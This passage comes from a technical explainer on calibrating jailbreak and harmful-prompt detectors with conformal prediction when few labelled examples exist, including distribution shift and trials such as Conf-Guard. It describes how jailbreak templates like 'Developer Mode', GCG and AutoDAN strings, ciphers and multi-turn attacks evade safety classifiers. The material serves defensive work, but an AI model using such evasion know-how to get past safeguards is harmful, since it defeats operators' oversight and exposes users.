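The team can split the 40 prompts unevenly. Keeping 29 for calibration preserves the 95% guarantee but leaves 11 as references. Keeping nine for calibration leaves 31 references, but the threshold then depends on the lowest of nine scores. The best split depends on how quickly the detector improves with more references, and the team can't measure that without using up more prompts.

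Recent detectors of this type avoid the problem by using far more data. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) use the nearest-neighbour score described above. They call the method training-free, but their codebook (the reference set) holds 13,811 harmful prompts, and they choose the threshold on a separate validation set.

Their experiments also show why a threshold applies only to the reference set it was calibrated with. On test prompts machine-translated into Russian, going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 65% to 82% and the false positive rate from 23% to 44%. An extra reference prompt can raise a nearest-neighbour score but never lower it, for harmful and benign prompts alike. A team that calibrates with 20 references and then adds the other 20 without recalibrating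 should expect more false alarms.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) replaces individual references with prototypes, the centres of clusters of harmful and benign examples. The detector scores a prompt by how close it is to the nearest prototype of each kind. It needs 66% to 75% fewer labels than a comparable classifier, but building the prototypes and choosing the threshold still takes 1,488 labelled examples on the smallest of the paper's four datasets and 15,846 on the largest. Neither paper shows how such a detector performs with 20 references.

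### Full conformal prediction

Like splitting, full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, treats old and new prompts alike, but it uses all 40 harmful prompts both to build the detector and to set its threshold. When a new prompt arrives, the system adds it to the 40 as if it were harmful, builds the detector from all 41, and scores every prompt in the same way. If at most three of the old prompts score at or below the new one, the system lets the new prompt through. Otherwise it flags it. Neither the detector nor the scoring depends on which prompt came last, so the rank argument applies and the average miss rate is at most 4/41.

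The recipe should compare each prompt with the other 40. If every prompt may match itself, all 41 score 1 and the system flags everything, so the result isn't useful even though the recipe is symmetric.

For the nearest-neighbour detector, this procedure reduces to a fixed threshold. The new prompt can raise an old prompt's score only by becoming its nearest neighbour, and the raised score is then the similarity between the two. That similarity can't exceed the new prompt's own score, which is its similarity to the closest old prompt. So adding the new prompt never changes which old prompts score at or below the new one. The team can compare each of its 40 prompts with the other 39 once, set the threshold at the 4th-lowest of those leave-one-out scores, and keep all 40 as references. The bound of 4/41 still holds, and screening takes no more computation than before.

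This shortcut works only if each prompt is a separate request. If the 40 prompts are ten requests in four wordings each, every prompt has three near-copies among the references and scores close to 1. A new request has no near-copies, so the threshold is again too high. Leaving out all four wordings together fixes the scores, but the team then has only ten independent requests to calibrate on.

Prototype detectors need almost as little computation if the prototype is a plain average, since the system only has to update the average and recompute 41 similarities. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues note in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) that full conformal prediction is usually practical for prototype networks with few examples, because these networks need no retraining. Qiu and Li's detector is a harder case because they also fine-tune its embedding model on the examples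 used to build its prototypes.

With a fine-tuned guard model, full conformal prediction would require a new training run for every incoming prompt. It might not work well even with unlimited compute. A flexible model trained on a benign prompt labeled harmful may give that prompt a high score just because of the label, and the system would flag it.

Full conformal prediction also loses the high-confidence guarantee from the previous section. Every score depends on all the prompts, so the scores are no longer independent and the 18.3% limit doesn't apply.

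### Cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Cross-conformal prediction limits the number of detectors by building them in advance. With five folds, the team divides its 40 harmful prompts into five groups of eight and builds five detectors, each from the 32 prompts outside one group. Each detector then scores the eight prompts left out of its training. When a new prompt arrives, all five detectors score it, and the system counts how many of the 40 held-out scores are at or below the score the same detector gave the new prompt. If the count is three or less, the system lets the prompt through.

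The jackknife+ is the extreme case of this, leaving out one prompt at a time. It is usually used to put intervals around numerical predictions, but the same comparisons work for detector scores. The team builds 40 detectors from 39 prompts each, and compares a new prompt with each old one using the detector trained on neither. An ordinary jackknife would score the new prompt with one detector built from all 40, which in general has no distribution-free guarantee.

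The price is a weaker bound of about twice the target error. To see where the two comes from, imagine that any of the 41 prompts could have been the new one. For each pair, build a detector from the other 39 and compare the two scores. A prompt goes through if it fails to score strictly lower than its opponent in at most three of its 40 comparisons. Let m be the number of prompts that would go through. These m prompts have m(m − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves, and each comparison produces at least one failure. Since each prompt can have only three,

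m(m − 1)/2 ≤ 3m,

so m is at most 7. The new prompt is equally likely to be any of the 41, and its chance of being missed is at most 7/41, or 17.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tournament lemma of this kind in their treatment of cross-conformal prediction.

The miss rate gets near that bound only if the detector's rankings change erratically when one prompt is left out. If the rankings barely change, the comparisons are close to those of a single symmetric detector, and the miss rate should be close to 4/41. A team that wants a proven miss rate of at most 10% can let a prompt through only when the count is at most one. The same argument then bounds the miss rate at 3/41, or 7.3%, but there are more false positives.

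Five folds need fewer detectors, but the worst-case bound is looser at this sample size. Each fold gives a valid p-value based on eight prompts, and if the count is three or less, the five p-values average at most 8/45. The probability that an average of valid p-values is at or below a given level can be up to twice that level, so the bound is 16/45, or about 36%.

| Method | Harmful prompts behind each detector | Bound on average miss rate | Detectors to build |
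|---|---:|---:|---|
| Split, 20 and 20 | 20 | 9.5% | 1 |
| Full conformal | 41, including the new prompt | 9.8% | 1 for every new prompt |
| Jackknife+ | 39 | 17.1% | 40 |
| Cross-conformal, five folds | 32 | 36% | 5 |

For nearest-neighbour and simple prototype detectors, full conformal prediction is the natural choice unless the team needs a high-confidence guarantee. Fine-tuned detectors are harder to handle because using five folds requires five training runs and then running five models on every prompt, while the jackknife+ requires 40 of each. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) likewise describes the computation needed for full conformal prediction as extremely high, and says the fold-based methods have a milder version of the same problem. A team that wants a fine-tuned detector would usually do better to use a guard model that others have trained on different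 data and keep all 40 prompts for calibration.

### Borrowing from related tasks

The other way to make do with 40 prompts is to add outside data. Fisch and colleagues use auxiliary tasks, which are similar problems with plenty of examples. For a harmful-prompt detector, each auxiliary task might be one known type of attack, and the target task a new type with only a few examples.

Their method uses some of the auxiliary tasks to train a scoring model that adapts to a task from a few examples, and a second model that predicts the threshold from those examples' leave-one-out scores. The prediction has no guarantee by itself, so the method tests predicted thresholds on held-out auxiliary tasks, measures how often they fail, and applies a single correction that brings average coverage up to the target. In effect, it runs conformal calibration with whole tasks in place of prompts.

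In tests with 16 examples per class, the models chose from ten possible labels and returned a set that should contain the right one 95% of the time. Sixteen examples are too few for ordinary conformal prediction at that level, so it returned all ten labels every time. With auxiliary tasks, the average set shrank to 3.80 labels for images and 1.65 for relations between entities in a sentence, and the sets still contained the right label 95% of the time. At a 90% target, where the ordinary method already worked, the improvement was smaller, from 4.22 labels to 2.85 for images and from 1.84 to 1.39 for relations.

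The guarantee is still distribution-free because it assumes no shape for the scores, but it requires the tasks to be exchangeable. The new attack type has to be like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, which is doubtful if somebody invented it because the old ones had stopped working. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% also takes at least nine held-back attack types, for the same reason that it takes nine calibration prompts, and in practice many more. The chemistry experiment used 208 tasks for training alone.

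The 10% miss rate is also an average over attack types, so a detector can miss 40% of one type and still meet the guarantee if its miss rates on the others are low enough. Fisch and colleagues offer a version with a stated confidence level, but that confidence covers the sampling of examples within the auxiliary tasks, and the result is still an average over tasks.

### Borrowing synthetic prompts

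A language model can write a thousand harmful prompts in minutes. Treating them as real calibration data would give a precise threshold for synthetic prompts, but nobody knows how closely those resemble what attackers type. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data but limits its influence using the real data.

For each position in the ranking of real scores, Bashari and colleagues compute a window of synthetic scores where the real score would probably fall if the two sources were identical. They move a new prompt's score to the nearest synthetic score inside the window for its position, then apply the threshold from the synthetic set. The setting β controls the width of the windows, each of which would contain the real score with probability at least 1 − β if the sources matched. They use β = 0.4.

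The procedure amounts to taking the synthetic threshold and clipping it to the range between two of the real scores. With 40 real harmful prompts, 1,000 synthetic ones, a 10% target and β = 0.4, the formula sets the ends of that range at the 2nd-lowest and 6th-lowest real scores. The average miss rate therefore stays between 2/41 and 6/41, or 4.9% and 14.6%, however bad the synthetic prompts are. If the synthetic prompts are good, the threshold varies less from one calibration set to another than it would with real prompts alone.

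Image experiments by Bashari and colleagues show why the limits matter. For each of 30 classes, they combined 15 real photographs with 1,000 generated ones and aimed for 98% coverage. The real photographs alone were too few for the ordinary method, which returned all 30 labels. For the admiral butterfly, calibrating on generated images alone produced label sets that included the right label only 6.9% of the time. The combined method included it 93.6% of the time, with an average of 6.1 labels per set. This is below the 98% target but consistent with the theoretical minimum of about 93.7%, given sampling error.

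The worst-case guarantee holds however the synthetic data relate to the real data, even if the team selects synthetic prompts by looking at the real ones. It does require the real prompts to be exchangeable with later ones and the synthetic scores to have no ties, which a little random noise can ensure. But the guarantee is no stronger than the real prompts alone can support. At a 1% target, the formula for 40 real prompts gives a usable threshold with a worst-case miss rate of 1/41, or 2.4%. The team could get the same bound without synthetic data by setting the threshold at its lowest real score. Actually achieving 1% depends on the synthetic prompts being realistic, which the team can't check.

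Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) make this trade explicit in a successor paper, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*. They run an ordinary method three times: on the real data at the target error rate, on the real data at a slightly higher rate, and on the real and synthetic data together. In the running example, with a 10% target and a 15% ceiling, the two runs on real data set thresholds at the 4th-lowest and 6th-lowest scores. The final threshold is the one from the combined data, or the nearer of those two scores if it falls outside them. The system therefore never flags more than it would with real data alone at the 10% target, and its average miss rate never exceeds 15%. Bashari and colleagues call the extra five percentage points an "admission cost". In one protein-structure example with a 5% target and a 10% ceiling, the method rejected every part of a predicted structure when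 it used real data alone, and 85.6% when it used the combined data, with an error of about 7%.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) borrows from both earlier tasks and synthetic data. It uses the gaps between real and synthetic results on the earlier tasks to judge how far to trust synthetic data on a new one, so it again assumes that tasks are exchangeable.

### Extrapolating the tail

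If a team needs a threshold below its lowest harmful score, it can try to predict how the scores continue. Pasche and colleagues borrow a method from flood forecasting, where engineers have to plan for water levels that nobody has yet recorded. A theorem in extreme-value statistics says that, for most distributions, the part beyond a high enough cut-off u looks like a generalized Pareto distribution. With scores reversed so that large values are the dangerous ones, the chance of exceeding y is approximately

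P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. The method estimates both from the scores beyond u and then reads off a threshold outside the range of the data.

That estimate is often too optimistic, so Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a 1% error rate, they could take a 99.5% interval for the score that only 0.5% of cases exceed. The 0.5% chance that the interval misses the true score and the 0.5% of cases above that score add up to about 1%. The proof is simple and correct, but it assumes that the interval has its stated coverage. With a finite sample, the coverage depends on how well the Pareto curve fits, so the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

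In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points, the most cautious version of the method met its target in nearly every setting, even for error rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The ordinary conformal rule gave infinite intervals in most of these cases. But at the smallest sample size and the strictest target, the calculation failed numerically in 85% of runs. Those runs had 50 scores beyond the cut-off, which was set at the top 5%. With the same cut-off, the team would have two scores to estimate two parameters from.

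The harmful prompts with the lowest detector scores may also be of a different kind from the rest. Suppose one harmful prompt in 50 is in a language the detector can't process, and all of these score near zero. A sample of 40 harmful prompts has a 45% chance of containing none of them. The fitted curve would then describe only the tail of the other prompts' scores, and a threshold set for a 1% miss rate could miss at least 2% of harmful prompts, however well the curve fitted the sample.

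## What happens to the error rate when new prompts differ from the calibration prompts?

All the guarantees so far assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, which is rarely exactly true of safety data. A difference between the two sources is usually called distribution shift, and the calibration scores alone cannot show how much it changes the error rate.

### Where the mismatch comes from

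A team with no live traffic will probably take its 40 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, and prompts differ recognizably from one benchmark to another. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier to guess which of 18 public datasets a prompt came from, using features of a language model's internal activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for random guessing. Live traffic presumably differs from any one benchmark at least as much as benchmarks differ from each other.

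Selection by an earlier filter is harder to notice. Suppose an operator builds the calibration set from 40 harmful prompts that staff found while reviewing flagged traffic. If the old filter missed 20% of harmful prompts, none of those can be in the set. If the old filter also used the same detector, all 40 prompts score above the old threshold, so the new threshold will also be above the old one. The system then misses the original 20% plus an average of 9.8% of the rest, or about 28%.

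Filtering can also leave jailbreaks in the benign data. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched a public collection of chats for jailbreaks. They had a model answer each prompt, then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool flagged as toxic, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that got a harmless answer would have stayed in the benign set.

Prompts also change over time as people find new uses for chatbots and attackers invent new methods. A change in the mix of known attacks is the easiest to guard against. This is because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds within every category still holds when the categories become more or less common. In the earlier example with ten prompts in each of four categories, setting a single threshold at the lowest of the 40 scores limits the average miss rate to 1/11, or 9.1%, for each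 category and therefore for any mixture of the four, but not for prompts from a fifth category.

### Forty prompts from four templates

Many jailbreaks are templates, fixed texts with a gap for the harmful request. One popular template told ChatGPT to act as if it had a "Developer Mode". A few templates can easily be turned into a large dataset. Piet and colleagues made 3,000 jailbreak prompts from 76 templates, giving each prompt a different request.

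Suppose the team's 40 harmful prompts are four templates with ten requests each. In the extreme case, the detector's score depends only on the template, so all ten prompts from a template get about the same score. The 4th-lowest of the 40 scores is then the score of the lowest-scoring template. If templates are exchangeable, a fifth template has a 1/5 chance of scoring below the other four. The average miss rate on new templates is therefore 20%, about twice what the team would expect.

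*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* gives the full distribution of the true miss rate for this case. If the 40 prompts come from four independent templates, they carry no more information about new templates than four prompts would, so the true miss rate follows Beta(1, 4) instead of Beta(4, 37). It exceeds the 10% target in 66% of draws, and its 95th percentile is 53% instead of 18.3%.

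Real detectors' scores also depend on the request, so the loss is usually smaller. If two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they fall below a given cut-off, then 40 prompts, ten from each of four templates, estimate the share below that cut-off about as well as seven independent prompts would. The seven comes from a standard survey-sampling formula, 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5).

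The remedy is to calibrate by group. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, suggest drawing one observation at random from each group and applying the ordinary method to those. They recommend repeating the draw and combining the results. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) introduces hierarchical conformal prediction, which keeps all the observations but gives every group the same total weight. With K templates, the prompts from each template equally share a weight of 1/(K + 1). The unseen template gets the remaining 1/(K + 1), and the method assumes its score is the worst possible. The team then picks the highest threshold at which the unseen template's weight and the weight of all prompts below the threshold add up to at most 10%.

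| How the 40 prompts arose | Threshold at a 10% target | Bound on average miss rate for a new template |
|---|---|---:|
| 4 templates, 10 prompts each | none, flag everything | 0% |
| 10 templates, 4 prompts each | lowest score | 9.1% |
| 20 templates, 2 prompts each | 3rd-lowest score | 9.5% |
| 40 templates, 1 prompt each | 4th-lowest score | 9.8% |

The minimum sample sizes given earlier therefore apply to the number of templates. A 1% target needs 99 templates, so 3,000 prompts from 76 templates would not be enough. If the team can choose how it collects data, it should look for more templates before adding requests to the ones it has.

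Whether the number of prompts or the number of templates matters depends on whether future prompts use new templates. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats observations from a new group separately from further observations from a group already in the data. If attackers kept using the same four templates, ten examples of each would be useful. A random split of the 40 prompts tests only this easier case, because both halves contain the same templates, so the miss rate can look low until a new template appears.

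### How far the error rate can move

The standard measure of how much two sources differ is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Here P is the calibration source, Q is the new source, and A can be any set of prompts. The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that share no prompts. At a distance of 0.3, replacing 30% of one source's prompts could turn it into the other.

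For a fixed threshold, the prompts that score below it are one such set, so the miss rates on the two sources differ by at most d. Averaging over calibration sets gives

average miss rate on new prompts ≤ α + d.

Correia and Louizos (2025) prove in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the miss rate can exceed its target by as much as the distance between the distributions of calibration prompts and new prompts. With a 10% target and a distance of 0.3, the miss rate can reach 40%.

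A simple case comes close to this limit. Suppose 30% of harmful prompts are now in a cipher that the detector can't read, so they all score near zero. If the cipher prompts replace prompts that the detector used to catch, the average miss rate rises from 9.8% to 39.8%. If they replace a random 30% of harmful prompts, it rises to 36.8%. If the new prompts were instead more blatant than the old ones, the miss rate would fall.

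The distance adds to the high-confidence limit in the same way, raising it from 18.3% to 48.3% for the 4th-lowest score. A larger calibration set doesn't reduce the distance. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) used 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957 counties. The standard method achieved 74.3% coverage in those counties, against a target of 90%.

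The distance is added to the target error rate, so it affects strict targets most. With a distance of 0.05, a 10% limit becomes 15%, which may be tolerable, but a 1% limit becomes 6%.

Barber and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which holds even if the prompts are not independent. The team first gives each calibration prompt a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for prompts that it expects to resemble new ones. The coverage gap, which is the amount by which coverage can fall short of its target, then satisfies

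coverage gap ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Each dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all 41 scores and their joint distribution after swapping the new prompt's score with the i-th calibration score. If the prompts are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero. With all weights equal to 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the gap is at most about the average dᵢ.

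This bound is sometimes looser than the simpler one. For independent prompts whose sources are a distance δ apart, Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ². If all 40 calibration prompts come from one source and δ is 0.3, dᵢ is at most 0.51, and the resulting limit on the miss rate is about 60%, compared with 40% from the simpler bound.

The general bound is more useful when some calibration prompts are more relevant than others. Suppose 30 come from current traffic and ten from an old benchmark that might be completely different. With equal weights, those ten can raise the miss rate by as much as 10/41, or 24 percentage points. Giving them zero weight removes this possible increase, and the remaining 30 are still enough to set the threshold at the 3rd-lowest score.

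For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. If each step adds 0.001 to the distance between sources, the error rate with 40 equally weighted prompts can exceed its target by at most 4 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by 0.95 at each step lowers that limit to 2.7 points, but smaller weights also reduce the effective amount of data. With a factor of 0.9, the new prompt, which always has a weight of 1, accounts for 10.1% of the total weight. The method has to treat its score as the worst possible, so at a 10% target it would flag every prompt.

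Weights based on age don't help much with sudden changes either. If everything changed five prompts ago, the factor of 0.95 still allows a gap of about 70 points. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if new data don't resemble the old at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Why 40 prompts cannot measure the distance

Estimating d between whole prompts and adding it to the target does not give a useful limit on the miss rate. If a classifier can tell two equally common sources apart with 96.6% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.93, which puts the limit over 100%. Two samples of 40 prompts will also usually have no prompt in common, even if they come from the same source, so comparing them directly does not show how far apart the sources are.

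The distance between detector scores is a better choice. Barber and colleagues stress that it can be much smaller than the distance between the prompts themselves, since the scores may not depend on most of what distinguishes them, and the bound still holds. But 40 scores from each source are too few to estimate it well. Suppose the team sorts the scores into ten bins that are equally likely under the calibration source and compares the shares in each bin. Even if nothing has changed, sampling noise alone will make the estimated distance about 0.27 on average, which is almost as large as the shift in the example.

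For a threshold rule, the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions is enough to bound the change in error rate. With 40 prompts on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the standard test for such a gap, can't rule out chance at the 5% level unless the observed gap is at least about 0.3. A sample of 40 may also contain no prompts of a rare kind that the detector always misses, as with the unreadable language in the previous section.

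Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate from samples, so they use other distances between score distributions. Their main bounds cover the gap averaged over all possible targets, not the gap at a 10% target. One version needs labelled data from the new source. Another uses unlabelled data by considering the scores each case would have under every possible label, but it can be loose. Unlabelled traffic to a harmful-prompt detector is nearly all benign, so it contains little information about how harmful prompts score.

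If the team had 40 labelled harmful prompts from the new source, it would do better to calibrate on them directly than to keep the old threshold and estimate how wrong it might be.

### Detectors on unfamiliar sources

With no reliable estimate of the distance, the best evidence comes from testing detectors on data from sources they haven't seen. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activations. In cross-validation where every dataset contributed to both training and testing, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, counting two similar ones as one, and trained the probe on the rest. The AUC on the held-out data fell to 0.912.

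AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probe misordered 4 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and benign prompts in ordinary testing, and 88 in 1,000 on unseen datasets.

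That is a large drop in AUC, but AUC doesn't measure the miss rate. It depends only on the order of the scores and covers every possible threshold, while a miss rate is measured at one threshold. If every prompt from a new source scored 0.2 lower, harmful and benign alike, the AUC for that source would be unchanged, but a fixed threshold could miss many more harmful prompts. AUC can also fall because benign prompts score higher, which doesn't affect the miss rate at a fixed threshold.

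Fomin also reports results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which are closer to what an operator needs. The errors varied enormously between datasets.

| Dataset left out of training | Contents | Error at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|
| InjecAgent | malicious instructions in tool outputs | 1.1% missed |
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 9.2% missed |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 44.2% missed |
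| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 57.2% missed |
| Dolly | benign instructions | 0.4% flagged |
| Enron | ordinary emails | 17.4% flagged |

A team that calibrated on AdvBench for a 10% miss rate would have set a threshold close to 0.5 and missed more than half of HarmBench, even though both datasets consist of harmful requests. This comparison is rough, because leaving out a different dataset produces a slightly different probe. Across individual datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

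The AUC also fell with three other language models, by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent with one model and none of it with another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, but none improved overall accuracy on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 points.

These tests didn't use conformal thresholds, but a conformal threshold would be vulnerable to the same changes in scores. It would still pass a test on a random split of the pooled data, because random splitting makes the calibration and test prompts exchangeable whatever the data are like. Trials that hold out whole attack strategies are therefore more informative. But Fomin notes that the gap between benchmarks may be larger or smaller than the gap between benchmarks and live traffic.

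### Jailbreaks over ten months

Piet and colleagues studied change over time using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. To reconstruct what people might have sent, they drew most of the jailbreaks from a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. They drew ten for each day, favouring templates that were popular or rapidly gaining votes.

A small language model fine-tuned only on the first month of data saw its miss rate rise from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. An extra five percentage points might be acceptable for a team with a 10% target, but not for one that had promised 1%.

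This drift was slow enough for the detector to keep up without new human labels. Piet and colleagues retrained it every week, using its own verdicts on that week's prompts as labels, and it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. But when the human labels covered only the first week, the retrained detector caught 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly less than the 98.0% caught without retraining. A team with 40 harmful prompts is closer to this second case, and would also have to recalibrate after each round of retraining.

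The retrained detector did much worse on sudden changes. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that were not in its data: GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string to a request, and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreak text automatically. It caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. The 2,800 test prompts came from 24 GCG strings and 32 AutoDAN texts, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,800 independent prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain miss rates of around 90%.

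If 30% of harmful traffic switched to a method that the detector missed 90% of the time, and the rest still had a miss rate of 9.8%, the overall miss rate would be about 34%. The example with a distance of 0.3 is therefore plausible. The data are from 2023, and newer detectors have probably been trained on both attacks, but they can't have been trained on future ones. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers who do know could adapt and raise the miss rate further.

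### Benign prompts are easier to keep up to date

The false-positive rate is less exposed to distribution shift than the miss rate, because an operator can refresh the benign calibration set with a random sample of last week's traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 400 will contain 0.4 harmful prompts on average, so nearly all of it is usable. Any harmful prompts in the sample will tend to have high scores and raise the threshold. The false-positive rate then falls below the guaranteed level, but the detector misses more harmful prompts.

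The sample still has to be representative. If a few heavy users wrote most of the 400 prompts, those prompts form clusters just as jailbreak templates do, and the operator may want to take one prompt per user. Benign use can also change abruptly, e.g. when a chatbot gains access to email. The probe in Fomin's tests flagged 0.4% of Dolly's instructions but 17.4% of Enron's emails, so such a change could push the false-positive rate above a 1% target. The operator would soon find out, because people complain about refused requests and staff can check a sample of the flags. It could then recalibrate on the new traffic within days.

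Harmful prompts are much harder to sample. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, finding 40 in random traffic means labelling about 40,000 prompts. Labelling only the flagged prompts takes far less work, but it brings back the selection problem, because prompts that the detector misses never enter the calibration set. Misses also tend to go unnoticed, because a user who gets past the filter has no reason to report it.

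Even a perfect random sample of harmful prompts contains only attacks that people have already tried. An operator can reasonably assume that next week's benign traffic will look much like last week's, and can check soon afterwards whether it did. It has much less reason to assume this about attacks, because attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working. The operator can therefore recheck a 1% false-positive rate on current traffic every week, but an average miss rate of 9.8% applies only to harmful prompts like the 40 it already has.

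## What have trials on safety classifiers found?

Only a few published trials have set a conformal threshold on a safety classifier and then measured its errors on new data. *Conf-Guard* is the closest to the running example because it calibrates on malicious conversations and limits how many attacks get through. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails and limited false positives, with far more data than most safety teams have. In both trials, error rates were close to or below their targets when the calibration and test data came from the same source. The rank argument already implies this result, so the trials' drawbacks and failures are more informative.

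### Halting a conversation in time

Attackers can spread a request over several messages, each of which looks harmless by itself. *Conf-Guard* scores a conversation after every turn and halts it at the first turn whose score reaches the threshold. (The paper reverses the scores, so its system halts when a score is low enough.) In the main version, the chatbot writes a reply, the detector scores it, and the user sees it only if the score is below the threshold. Another version scores the user's message before the chatbot answers, so the chatbot doesn't write replies that nobody will see.

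Calibration needs malicious conversations with a label on the first harmful reply. The system stops an attack in time if the score reaches the threshold at that reply or at any earlier turn. Each conversation can therefore be reduced to its highest score up to and including that reply, and the usual rank rule applies to these peaks. With 40 malicious conversations and a 10% target, the team would use the 4th-lowest peak as the threshold, and on average at most 4/41 of new attacks would succeed. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because only whole conversations have to be exchangeable.

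The system halts a benign conversation if any turn reaches the threshold, so longer conversations are more likely to be halted. The false refusal rate is the share of benign conversations that the system halts, which is the false-positive rate measured per conversation. As with single prompts, calibrating on malicious examples sets no upper limit on this rate.

The detector score can come from an existing guard model, but the paper also proposes an outlier score that needs no harmful examples at all. It is the average distance between the reply's embedding and those of its k nearest neighbours in a reference set of benign turns:

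score(z) = (1/k) × Σ ‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖.

Here φ is the embedding model, and the sum runs over the k nearest benign turns z′, with k = 5 in the experiments. A reply unlike anything in the benign set gets a high score. This method suits a team with few harmful prompts, because the team can build the detector from benign data and keep every harmful example for calibration.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is to add them. The system can also halt as soon as either score reaches its threshold, which keeps the guarantee without any adjustment. If it halts only when both scores have reached their thresholds, each score has to meet half the target error rate. For a 10% target, that means 5% each, and 15 conversations are too few to set a threshold for a 5% error rate.

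### Results on matched conversations

Since no suitable dataset existed, *Conf-Guard* generated two by having one language model attack another, using 13 multi-turn strategies on ten topics. One used two Gemini models and the other used two GPT models. A third dataset combined attacks by human testers with benign chats from a public collection. Each dataset had two versions, one where the target model behaved normally and one where its instructions made it comply with the final request.

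The model-written datasets each had 416 malicious conversations for calibration and 208 for testing. Of the two versions with human attacks, one had 178 for calibration and 89 for testing, and the other had 168 and 86. The team tried six detector set-ups on replies and seven on user messages in each of the six datasets, for a total of 78 configurations. It found no violations of the guarantee beyond small dips that chance could explain.

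That is weaker evidence than 78 separate successes would be, because all the configurations for one dataset share the same conversations, so a lucky calibration set would help all of them. The tests were also too small to detect an error rate modestly above the target. At a true error rate of 10%, sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way with 208 test conversations and about 6 with 89.

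In the versions where the target model behaved normally, the results also depend on the model's refusals, because an attack that the model refuses counts as stopped whatever the detector does. In the human-attack data, the share of successful attacks never rose above 51%, even at settings where the detector let every first malicious message through. A 10% limit on successful attacks would therefore allow the detector to miss about a fifth of the harmful replies. The high-compliance versions reflect the detector's miss rate more clearly.

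The table shows how many attacks succeeded in those versions when the detector was WildGuard, usually in combination with the outlier score.

| Source of attacks | 1% false refusals | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human testers | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini model | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT model | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

An operator could hold the miss rate to 10% on GPT-written attacks while halting almost no benign conversations. Every detector in the trial missed at least 19% of the human-written attacks, even when it halted 15% of benign conversations. A conformal threshold with a 10% target would still have met its guarantee on the human-written attacks, but by halting a larger share of benign conversations.

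The targets behind the 5% column show the same trade-off. If the operator refused only 5% of benign conversations, it could promise to limit successful attacks to 55.5% for human testers (47.2% observed), 14.5% for the Gemini attacker (12.5% observed) and 3.0% for the GPT attacker (3.4% observed). The GPT attacker's rate exceeded its target by about one conversation in 208.

The outlier score alone did surprisingly well. At 5% false refusals, 9.6% of the GPT-written attacks succeeded against it, compared with 28.4% against Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. For the Gemini-written attacks, the figures were 30.8% and 47.6%. These results probably overstate the outlier score's performance, because the benign test conversations came from the same generator as the benign reference set. Live traffic would be more varied, and more of it would look unusual.

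Language models also supplied the labels. Three people checked a tenth of the malicious conversations in the high-compliance datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels on average, but all three gave the same answer for only 90.4% of turns. Some labels are debatable. In the paper's worked example, a user asks about unorthodox ways sports fans have unsettled opponents, and the chatbot mentions fireworks outside a hotel and a coach who turned off the hot water. The dataset labels that reply a jailbreak, and halting the conversation there counts as a success for the method, several turns before the conversation reaches deepfakes. A few labels like this could change a threshold that depends on the lowest peaks.

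### Calibrating on 15 to 60 conversations

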